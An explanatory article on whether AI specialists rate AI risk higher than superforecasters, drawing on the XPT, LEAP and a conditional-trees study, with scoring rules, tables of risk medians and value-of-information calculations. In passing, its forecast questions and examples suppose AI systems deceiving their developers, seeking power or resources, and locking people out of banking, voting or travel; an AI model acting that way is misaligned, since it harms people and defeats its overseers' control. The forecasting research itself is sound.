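# Do AI experts overweight AI? Specialists and skilled generalists in forecasting panels

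## Who are the experts and generalists, and what would count as overweighting AI?

A forecasting panel is a group of people who make numerical forecasts of future events, usually by answering the same list of questions. Since 2022, several panels that answered questions about artificial intelligence (AI) have included both AI specialists and superforecasters. AI specialists, or AI experts, are included because they work on AI professionally. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about geopolitics and economics.

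Specialists have tended to give higher estimates of AI risk than generalists. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants, specialists were more pessimistic about humanity's prospects than superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this difference was most marked for long-run threats from AI. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, sides with the generalists, thinking it more likely that experts on catastrophic risks are too pessimistic than that superforecasters are too optimistic.

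"AI experts overweight AI" can therefore mean either that specialists give AI more weight than skilled generalists do, or that they give it too much weight. Comparing the two groups can test the first claim, but the second requires separate evidence of how specialists' views compare with the facts.

The difference matters to anyone who reads a panel's headline figure, because the figure depends on who sits on the panel. Clancy needed risk estimates to judge whether the benefits of science still outweigh the dangers of new technology, and his results changed a great deal depending on which group's estimates he used, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with an economist who helped to run the XPT. Governments also have to choose which group to rely on. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy,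 Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeated survey, LEAP, centred on the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Policy based on those experts' forecasts would repeat their mistake if they overweight AI, but moving it towards the superforecasters' numbers would make it worse if the superforecasters underweight AI.

### How a forecasting panel works

Panels need questions that somebody can settle later. For example, LEAP asked what percentage of US ride-hailing trips self-driving vehicles would provide in 2027 and 2030. The organisers specified the technical grade of vehicle that would count and gave a baseline of 0.27% for late 2024. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP study, explains his answer. He assumed that the share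 would roughly double each year, then considered how regulators, factories and accidents might affect that trend. He forecast 2.2% for 2027, compared with the median expert's 7.3%.

A question's wording can affect a forecast as much as the forecaster's opinion does. Another LEAP question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. A solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute has recognised it, which the institute's rules don't allow until at least two years after publication. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. Even a proof published in 2026 could not count by the end of 2027, so his 2% reflects the rule far more than any doubt about AI.

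Organisers usually summarise a group by its median, the middle answer once the answers are ranked. If five people say 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 60%, the median is 3% and the mean is 15.2%. The median keeps one extreme answer from dominating, but it hides disagreement. For example, the median LEAP expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more.

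Organisers can score forecasts once the outcome is known. For yes-or-no questions, the standard measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

The rule rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*. The score she should expect is

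q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when she reports what she believes. Statisticians call such a rule a proper scoring rule. LEAP uses rules of this kind to award accuracy prizes, including versions for questions with numerical answers. Murphy and colleagues point out that many earlier surveys of AI researchers paid people the same regardless of accuracy.

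### Who sits on the panels

The name "superforecaster" comes from a tournament sponsored in the 2010s by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators gave it to the most accurate 2% of forecasters in a given year. A smaller number earned it later through strong results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Forecasters typically predicted things like the winner of a foreign election or the price of gold. The best forecasters in one year tended to do well again the next.

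That is a real but limited credential, because the questions were short-range. Ezra Karger, the economist in the Rodriguez and Harris interview, adds that most research on forecasting concerns events with a true probability between 20% and 80%. A good record on such questions may or may not carry over to a fast-moving technology, or to disasters with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

"AI specialist" has no such entry test, and each study defines the term differently. The XPT's organisers advertised, received hundreds of expressions of interest, and screened people on publications and work history. They chose 80 experts on various dangers, including 32 on AI. LEAP started from lists of prominent people and ended with 339 respondents: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Many of LEAP's "AI experts" have therefore never built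 an AI system. Other surveys go to people who publish AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) concedes that its respondents are not, to its authors' knowledge, unusually skilled at forecasting, but argues that familiarity with the technology still puts them among the people best placed to guess.

A panel's makeup depends on who accepts an invitation as well as who receives one. Of the experts LEAP invited, 14% had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI; among those who responded, the share was 28%. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, and their main results did not change. The XPT may have lost people with strong views on both sides. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought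 the experts were wrong about these risks, and he suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to join.

Superforecasters also spent more time on the surveys than experts did, with a median of 90 minutes per survey compared with 44 in LEAP's first three rounds. Differences in their answers could partly reflect this difference in effort, as well as what each group knows.

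### Three senses of weight

Giving AI a lot of weight can mean at least three things, and a person can do one without the others.

The weight a forecaster gives AI can mean how large or how likely they think its effects are. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes how LEAP panelists place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that runs through credit cards, electricity and agriculture. A panelist who sees a 30% chance that AI will matter as much as agriculture gives AI more weight than one who sees a 10% chance.

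**Rank** is where a person places AI among other concerns. Among AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, one person might rank AI the most dangerous and another might rank it third. A risk can rank high even if its estimated probability is low. The XPT's superforecasters thought AI was very unlikely to wipe out humanity, but still more likely to do so than nuclear war.

**Informativeness.** A question about AI can also matter because its answer would change a wider belief. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, contrasts an ordinary question, whether the Democrats will win the next election, with a conditional one, how a win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Similarly, someone might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% but raise it to 28% if she learned that a developer had been forced to destroy a system that was seizing resources. She gives weight to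 the question of whether this will happen in this third sense, provided she also thinks the event has a fair chance of happening. Researchers call the expected change in belief the question's value of information.

Most of the evidence concerns size and probability, which the XPT and LEAP both measure for specialists and superforecasters. Rank has to be worked out from XPT answers, since every participant gave a probability for each of several dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of AI risk, but it compares these risks only with one another and has no generalist panel. The paper also warns that experts answered only within their own sub-areas, where they may be especially worried.

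Informativeness is the least studied. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) compared a few specialists with eight superforecasters, using only questions related to AI. They measured each question's value of information for a single larger question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The *AGI Readiness Index* on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, uses eight questions that workshop participants picked by imagining what they would ask an oracle just before artificial general intelligence arrived. The index records what one group found important, with no generalists for comparison.

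| Study | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Sense of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT (Karger and colleagues) | 32, among 80 experts on various risks | 89 | Probability; rank by inference |
| LEAP (Murphy and colleagues) | 339, including economists and policy researchers | 60 | Size and probability |
| McCaslin and colleagues | 21 interviewed, including experts on existential risk | 8 | Informativeness, among AI-related questions only |
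| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 | None | Rank, among AI risks only |

The most direct test would be to give both groups a mixed list of questions, some about AI and others about war, trade or disease, and ask how much each answer would change some broader belief. No known study has done this. The evidence on whether specialists overweight AI is therefore indirect, and has to come from the probabilities they give, the questions they choose as informative and their record of accuracy.

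### From a gap to an error

Suppose one forecaster puts 60% on some AI milestone arriving by the end of next year and another puts 20% on it. The gap is 40 percentage points, and nothing about it reveals who is mistaken. The outcome gives them these Brier scores:

| | Milestone arrives | Milestone does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster at 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Forecaster at 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

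One such result is weak evidence of which forecast was better judged. An event with a true chance of 20% happens one time in five, and when it does, a forecast of 20% scores worse than one that was too high.

A long run of similar questions is more informative. If the two forecasters keep answering 60% and 20%, the first has the better average score when the events happen more than 40% of the time, and the second does when they happen less often. At 40% they tie on 0.28, and both are wrong by 20 points, one giving AI too much weight and the other too little. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups in the XPT, because both could be too high or both too low.

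If the events happen 60% of the time, so that the first forecaster is exactly right, she needs about 24 independent questions before her expected lead is twice its standard error, a common rough test for ruling out luck. She needs many more when the forecasts are closer together. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI forecasting programs over a season of questions. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead on that contest's own scale, a lead well within the range of chance (p = 0.935). Questions about AI are also rarely independent. If progress in general speeds up, many milestones arrive early together, so twenty results may carry little more information than a handful.

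Scoring forecasts can also show that the higher forecast was still too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. On the pace of progress over that period, then, specialists gave AI more weight than the other groups did, but still too little. That finding does not carry over to forecasts of the chance of a catastrophe.

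Bad reasoning, as well as outcomes, can be evidence that a forecast is wrong. Clancy makes this kind of case against the experts, arguing that pessimists are drawn to the study of catastrophe and that their work seldom corrects their pessimism. Wide disagreement is also a warning sign, because when AI researchers answer the same question very differently, as they did in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, few of them can be close to the truth.

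The largest claims about AI must be judged mostly by the reasoning behind them. The XPT's first short-range questions have resolved, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports, but its central questions run to 2100. Even waiting would do little to show whose forecasts of the rarest events were better. If one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it never happens, their Brier scores differ by 0.0001. Short-range results can't easily substitute for long-range ones either, because the XPT's organisers found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried gave much the same answers about the next few years.

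## Do AI specialists rate AI risk higher than skilled generalists do?

In the XPT, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000.

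The specialists therefore did give AI risk a higher probability. It is less clear how much of the difference is specific to AI, because the XPT's experts were more pessimistic than its superforecasters about almost everything. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert across all fields gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe, while the median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. (Karger at one point quotes the 6% and 1% as estimates for AI in the Rodriguez and Harris interview, but they cover every cause.) Someone who thinks the world is fragile will give a high number for AI too, so the gap on AI needs to be compared with the gaps on nuclear weapons and disease.

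### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan in which subject experts and skilled forecasters would talk to each other, compete in teams for money, and converge on good estimates. Karger and colleagues report that after four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much.

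Published accounts differ on how many superforecasters and experts took part. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while the institute's other write-ups give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The other write-ups must be right, since Hadshar's own table includes answers from 88 superforecasters.

The organisers recruited superforecasters with help from Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. To find experts, they approached university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, which is one reason many of the experts had ties to effective altruism. Besides the AI specialists, 30 of whom gave a forecast for AI catastrophe, there were 14 experts on biological risk, about as many on nuclear weapons, and at least 15 "general existential-risk experts", who study threats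 to humanity as a whole. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that eight of the 14 biological-risk experts were graduate students and only one was a professor, and warns against treating them as representative of their field.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Later they joined teams, discussed one another's forecasts and wrote a joint document that gave the best case for the team's median, the cases for higher and lower figures, and the main points of disagreement. Most of the published medians come from the final stage, after this discussion. The exceptions are the figures for extinction and catastrophe from disease, which the organisers asked about only in surveys before and after the tournament because they worried that open discussion might produce dangerous information.

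Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters for accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, earning a higher score the closer those predictions were. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued rationales.

People with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well someone predicts other people's forecasts, tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth of scorers in each group, the median for AI extinction was 0.24% for AI specialists and 0.088% for superforecasters, a gap of less than threefold, compared with eightfold for the full groups. This is weak evidence for the lower numbers, because it rests on only five AI specialists and the score rewards knowing what other people think. Superforecasters scored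 higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar notes some evidence that people with better reciprocal scores are more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the link holds over decades. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no clear link between accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve and views of long-run risk, so ordinary accuracy hasn't helped to choose between the groups either.

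### The gap on AI compared with other risks

These are the medians for 2100, with each field's specialists beside the superforecasters:

| Risk by 2100 | Specialists in that field | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe** | | | | |
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
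| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| **Extinction** | | | | |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 | 0.48 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 0.99 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 5.6 | 0.008 |

The gap between specialists and superforecasters on catastrophe risk was unusually large for AI. Nuclear specialists put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at twice the superforecasters' estimate, while AI specialists put the risk of an AI catastrophe at more than five times the superforecasters' estimate. If the AI specialists' median had been only twice the superforecasters', it would have been about 4% instead of 12%.

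For extinction, whether the two groups differed most on AI depends on how the gap is measured. The institute's statement that they were furthest apart on AI refers to percentage points, and on that measure the gap is clearly largest for AI. As a ratio, the gap is 7.9 for AI and 7.4 for nuclear weapons, which is hardly a difference, especially as the medians come from 29 AI specialists and 13 nuclear specialists. The larger gap in percentage points is partly a result of arithmetic. If experts multiplied every superforecaster estimate by eight, the gap in points would be widest for the risk superforecasters rated highest, which for extinction was AI. This can't explain the result on catastrophe, where superforecasters rated nuclear weapons highest but the gap was still widest on AI.

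The hundredfold gap on engineered pathogens overstates the disagreement between superforecasters and experts. Only seven of the 14 biological-risk experts completed the final survey. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' estimate fell about tenfold while the experts' rose slightly, so the initial gap was roughly tenfold.

In general, the worse the outcome, the more the groups disagreed about it. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030 at 4%, and the four nuclear specialists who answered put it at 4.5%. The specialists' figure was double the superforecasters' for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, and more than seven times theirs for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed less about whether nuclear war would happen than about nuclear winter, the change in climate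 that might follow it. The gap also widened for disease, where experts' estimates were about 2.6 times the superforecasters' for an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity, and 3.8 times for one killing more than 10%. With AI, the gap was almost sixfold for a catastrophe and only a little larger for extinction, so much of the disagreement was over whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people.

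AI also stands out more at earlier dates. These are the ratios of specialists' estimates to superforecasters' for extinction:

| Extinction by | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 200 | 20 |
| 2050 | 37 | 12 |
| 2100 | 7.9 | 7.4 |

Despite the near-tie for 2100, AI specialists thought the danger could arrive much sooner than skilled generalists did. The 2030 ratio is fragile, however, because it compares two very small probabilities, 0.02% and 0.0001% (one in a million).

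Superforecasters may have rated the risk from AI as low because they doubted that very advanced AI would arrive in time. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and AI specialists gave 6%. Without that assumption, the same respondents had earlier given medians of 0.225% and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Hadshar reads this as a more than fourfold rise among superforecasters.

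That reading is doubtful because the follow-up question asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to be the cause. Its medians were 1% and 6%, the same as the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause among superforecasters and among all experts together. Participants may have become more worried once they assumed advanced AI, or they may have answered a broader question.

### Specialists on their own field and on others

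Specialists might rate a risk highly because it is their own subject. The forecasts of nuclear risk allow a test of this, because the institute published separate medians for nuclear specialists, experts in other fields and general existential-risk experts.

| Nuclear risk by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 8% | 0.55% |
| Experts in other fields | 8% | 0.19% |
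| General existential-risk experts | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Public | 10% | 2% |

Nuclear specialists were no more worried about catastrophe than other experts, and were slightly less worried for 2030 and 2050. All three kinds of expert gave about twice the superforecasters' figure, so knowledge of nuclear weapons can't explain the gap between experts and superforecasters. For extinction, nuclear specialists gave about three times the figure of experts in other fields, but general existential-risk experts gave an even higher one. The nuclear and general existential-risk groups had only 13 or 14 people each, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

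The XPT also gives a rough idea of how pessimistic AI specialists were about nuclear risk. They were by far the largest expert field in the XPT and, judging by the numbers in the other fields, made up more than half of the 45 "experts in other fields" who answered on nuclear catastrophe. That mixed group's median forecast was 2 times the superforecasters' for nuclear catastrophe and 2.6 times theirs for nuclear extinction. AI specialists' forecasts were 5.6 times the superforecasters' for AI catastrophe and 7.9 times theirs for AI extinction. If the mixed group's median is a fair guide to the AI specialists within it, they rated AI risk about three times as high as we would expect from their general pessimism.

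So part of the gap on AI looks like general pessimism and part looks specific to AI. The institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for disease and nuclear weapons, which fits general pessimism. The extra factor of three could arise because AI specialists know things others don't, or because they spend their days on a single danger. We can't tell which from these medians. A direct test would compare AI specialists' estimates of AI risk with those of other experts, but Hadshar's figures compare them only with those of superforecasters.

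People who work on a danger do not always rank it first. Williams writes that every kind of expert in the XPT considered disease the least likely of the three man-made risks to cause a catastrophe or extinction. The median forecasts for catastrophe support this, but those for extinction do not fully. The seven biological-risk experts gave a median 1% chance of extinction from engineered pathogens, higher than the 0.55% that nuclear specialists gave for extinction from nuclear causes.

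### Rank and level

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe (4%) was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (2.13%), but they thought extinction from AI (0.38%) was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons (0.074%). Hadshar rounds the fivefold difference up to roughly tenfold.

AI specialists gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI, and nuclear specialists gave 0.55% for extinction from nuclear weapons. The ratio of about five is almost the same as the superforecasters', even though the two groups' estimates of each risk differed by a factor of seven or eight. For catastrophe, the specialists' median was higher for AI (12%) than for nuclear weapons (8%), while the superforecasters' was higher for nuclear weapons.

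The ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk suggests roughly why superforecasters reversed the order. Their medians imply that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with about one nuclear catastrophe in 54, though a ratio of two medians need not match any one person's beliefs. XPT teams pointed out that a nuclear war would fall mostly on the Northern Hemisphere and would probably spare people in places like the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. Some argued that an AI system might use several weapons, including engineered diseases, or consume the resources that people need to survive. Others replied that it would have little reason to spend effort killing people in remote places.

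Whether superforecasters rate AI or nuclear weapons as the greater extinction risk also depends on the date. They rated nuclear weapons ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030. For extinction by 2050, they rated AI higher, at 0.03% compared with 0.01% for nuclear weapons.

In surveys before and after the XPT, participants also set priorities directly by dividing resources among different risks. They divided an extra $10,000, then the time of 100 new researchers, and then $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share on every question in both surveys, except that in the later survey superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the largest share of the $50 billion and put AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the time, even if it deserved less money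 than nuclear risk overall. The two groups could therefore agree that the next dollar should go to AI while disagreeing widely about the probability of disaster.

### Disagreement within each group

Individual estimates varied enormously around the medians. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding six people who answered exactly zero. The AI specialists' estimates ranged from about one in a thousand to near-certainty, apart from two much lower answers.

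Across all participants, again leaving out zeros, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37% for AI extinction and from about 1 in 140,000 to 4% for nuclear extinction. Forecasters could draw on almost 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons but had no such history for advanced AI. Even for nuclear weapons, one team remarked that different choices of base rate, the past frequency of similar events, could change the answer tenfold or more.

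Individual estimates differ by much more than the eightfold gap between the group medians. The most worried superforecasters gave estimates far above the AI specialists' median, and some specialists gave estimates below the superforecasters' median, so a person's group is a poor guide to their estimate.

The gap between the medians is still unlikely to be a fluke, since extreme answers barely move a median. A reader noted under the institute's announcement that, for extinction from any cause, the top of the 95% confidence interval around the median was about twice the bottom for superforecasters and about three times the bottom for field specialists. Comparisons between gaps are less certain. With a few dozen specialists in one field and 13 in another, a few different answers could have changed the order of the ratios for AI and nuclear extinction.

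### How wording changes very small probabilities

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When the question asked for a percentage, the median graduate put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%, close to the experts' 6%, and the chance of extinction from AI at 2%.

In a follow-up with the same sample, the organisers first showed people ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), lightning killing someone over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to answer in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold drop, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

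The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered. People may lean towards numbers between 1 and 99 when asked for percentages, and towards millions when shown examples in the millions. Karger tells Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such improbable events.

If a change of wording divided everyone's answers by the same number, the eightfold ratio between specialists and superforecasters would remain, although the gap in percentage points could become negligible. But if specialists were more sensitive to wording than superforecasters, part of the gap could come from asking for percentages.

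An employee of the institute, commenting personally under the announcement, expected the effect to be weaker among both groups than among the public, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a weaker effect could still be very large, and gave the hypothetical example of a thousandfold fall for superforecasters and a ten-thousandfold fall for experts. Those falls would lower the median estimate of AI extinction risk to about 3.8 in a million among superforecasters and 3 in a million among AI specialists, eliminating the gap between them.

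The background notes for the AI questions may have had a similar influence. They listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. Both groups could read the list, and the specialists ended up closer to those estimates. The list may have influenced them more, or they may already have held similar views.

AI's share of the extinction risk changed much less between versions than the graduates' probabilities did. Their median probability of extinction from AI was 40% of their median for extinction from any cause in the first version and 50% in the second, though both medians fell several hundred thousandfold. If forecasters behave the same way, it is safer to compare how they rank AI among other risks than to compare their exact probabilities.

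## Do the two groups find the same AI questions informative?

In 2023, McCaslin and colleagues asked sceptical superforecasters and worried AI experts how far the answers to 13 questions about possible developments would shift their estimates of extinction risk from AI. The two groups' rankings of the questions were almost unrelated. Experts found a question about whether anyone will have built safe, highly capable AI by 2070 most informative, while superforecasters chose one about AI systems shutting people out of banking, voting or travel by 2030.

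### From 24 interviews to 13 questions

The researchers first interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They found the experts through their funders and contacts and did not try to get a representative sample of the field. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction from AI above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The researchers added the superforecasters to include people with lower estimates.

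Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would greatly change it, usually one each for 2030, 2050 and 2070. They had to think each event was at least 10% likely. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

A team turned the answers into 75 questions that could be settled later. One interviewee had described a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of some important part of life and the response is inadequate. The team dropped the condition about an inadequate response and counted any of five events by 2030, such as AI systems stopping at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

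Seventy-five questions were too many to rate carefully, so the researchers made a shortlist of 13. Seven superforecasters and one forecaster with a comparable record spent about a minute judging each question. Five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators, who knew the worried experts' views well, stood in for the experts. The shortlist also included two popular questions from Metaculus and two picked at random from those that both sets of judges had placed in their bottom half.

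For the 2030 questions, the stand-ins' ratings tended in the opposite direction from those the real experts later gave. The experts also ranked one of the randomly picked questions, about AI buying goods without human involvement, second. The 2030 shortlist therefore probably suits the superforecasters better than the experts.

For the main survey, the researchers asked the same eight superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question. All eight had already taken part in a long structured debate with experts worried about AI, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Eleven experts also took the survey, but each answered only three or six randomly chosen questions, so each question has four to six expert ratings. On average, the experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 16.8%, and the superforecasters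 put it at 0.25%.

### Measuring the value of a question

An event can be important without being informative. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a forecaster who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% and sees a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people. If the attack wouldn't change her 3% estimate, the question of whether it will happen has no value of information for her.

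To put a number on this, let U be the event that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and c the event that the shorter-range question resolves "yes". A forecaster supplies three probabilities:

- P(U), her current probability of extinction from AI;
- P(c), her probability that c will happen;
- P(U|c), what her probability of extinction would become if c happened.

These fix a fourth, P(U|not c), because her two possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to her present one. The value of information is then

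VOI = P(c) · KL[P(U|c) ‖ P(U)] + P(not c) · KL[P(U|not c) ‖ P(U)].

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a forecaster who moves from an old probability *q* to a new probability *p* on a yes-or-no question, it is

KL[p ‖ q] = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero if she doesn't move and grows as she moves further. The VOI is also the improvement she should expect in her logarithmic score on U, another proper scoring rule, from learning the answer to c.

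The most she could learn is whether U itself will happen. The value of that knowledge is the entropy of U, a measure of her present uncertainty:

H(U) = −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U)).

McCaslin and colleagues divide VOI by H(U) and report the result as a percentage. Without the division, every question would score close to zero for people with very low estimates. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million can't consistently think there is more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of learning something that raises her estimate to 0.1%.

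For example, one superforecaster gave P(U) = 0.1%, P(c) = 0.5% and P(U|c) = 10% on the banking, voting and travel question, which the researchers call "administrative disempowerment". This forecaster's probability of U was therefore a hundred times higher given c.

1. If c does not happen, the probability of extinction falls to (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.1) / 0.995, or about 0.05%.
2. The divergence if c happens is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.999), or about 0.367. Multiplied by P(c), it contributes 0.00183.
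3. The divergence if c does not happen is about 0.00015, and multiplying by 0.995 barely changes it.
4. The VOI is therefore about 0.00198. The entropy of a 0.1% probability is 0.00791, so the question captures about 25% of the maximum.

This forecaster thinks the event is very unlikely, but half of their total extinction risk comes from cases where it happens (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). Suppose another forecaster also started with a 0.1% extinction risk and gave the event an 18% chance, but would raise the risk only to 0.15% if the event happened. Their score would be about 0.3%.

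### Which questions mattered to whom

The table gives each group's average score, as a percentage of the maximum, for the 13 questions that both groups rated.

| Question | Resolves by | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highly capable AI that passes tests of alignment | 2070 | 14.71% | 0.37% |
| High AI investment with weak safety | 2070 | 10.19% | 0.54% |
| AI matches humans in a broad exam | 2040 | 4.19% | 0.14% |
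| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 2050 | 3.00% | 1.59% |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 1.26% | 3.55% |
| AI does executives' jobs, or research productivity soars | 2050 | 1.12% | 0.26% |
| AI buys goods autonomously | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.02% |
| AI deceives its developers | 2030 | 0.85% | 0.98% |
| Deep learning revenue keeps doubling every two years | 2030 | 0.64% | 1.68% |
| AI arms race with no clear winner | 2030 | 0.37% | 0.26% |
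| Failing social institutions | 2050 | 0.25% | 0.26% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 2030 | 0.18% | 1.37% |
| AI passes a Turing test set for a public bet | 2030 | 0.15% | 0.27% |

(Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.)

The experts have the higher score on seven questions and the superforecasters on six. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.03, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

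The difference between the groups depends heavily on when the questions resolve. On the six questions that resolve after 2030, the experts' scores average 5.6% and the superforecasters' 0.5%. On the seven that resolve by 2030, the experts average 0.6% and the superforecasters 1.2%. The experts' preference for later questions is statistically significant (p = .043) and holds when any one question or respondent is removed. The superforecasters showed no clear preference for either period.

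The two groups sometimes differ more over what an answer would mean than over how much it matters. If nobody had built aligned, highly capable AI by 2070, the experts would on average raise their estimate of extinction risk by half, whereas the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this outcome as a sign that nobody had built such powerful AI. The experts seem to have imagined many powerful systems that nobody had made safe.

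The groups also disagreed about how informative a question on pathogens was. The question was whether specialists in virology and synthetic biology would agree by 2030 that people could probably create, fairly cheaply, a pathogen able to threaten human extinction. It ranked fourth of 13 for superforecasters and twelfth for experts. A "yes" would, on average, slightly lower the experts' estimates of AI risk. The superforecasters may have wanted to see a way AI could kill everyone, while the experts may have assumed that a dangerous AI would find one.

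The pathogen question and the one about failing institutions are the only two of the 13 that aren't about AI, although interviewees proposed both as signs of AI risk. They provide the study's closest comparison between AI questions and others. Both groups gave the institutions question almost the same low score, but the superforecasters found the pathogen question much more informative than the experts did. This fits the idea that experts pay relatively less attention to developments outside AI, but two questions are weak evidence, particularly when the outcome to predict is itself about AI.

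The groups agreed on some points. Both ranked administrative disempowerment first among the 2030 questions, and both put the power-seeking question in their top four overall. Both thought the Turing test bet was fairly likely to resolve "yes" but found it uninformative, because that result would hardly have changed anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

On this measure, AI experts give more weight than skilled generalists to some AI questions and less to others, depending especially on the question's time horizon.

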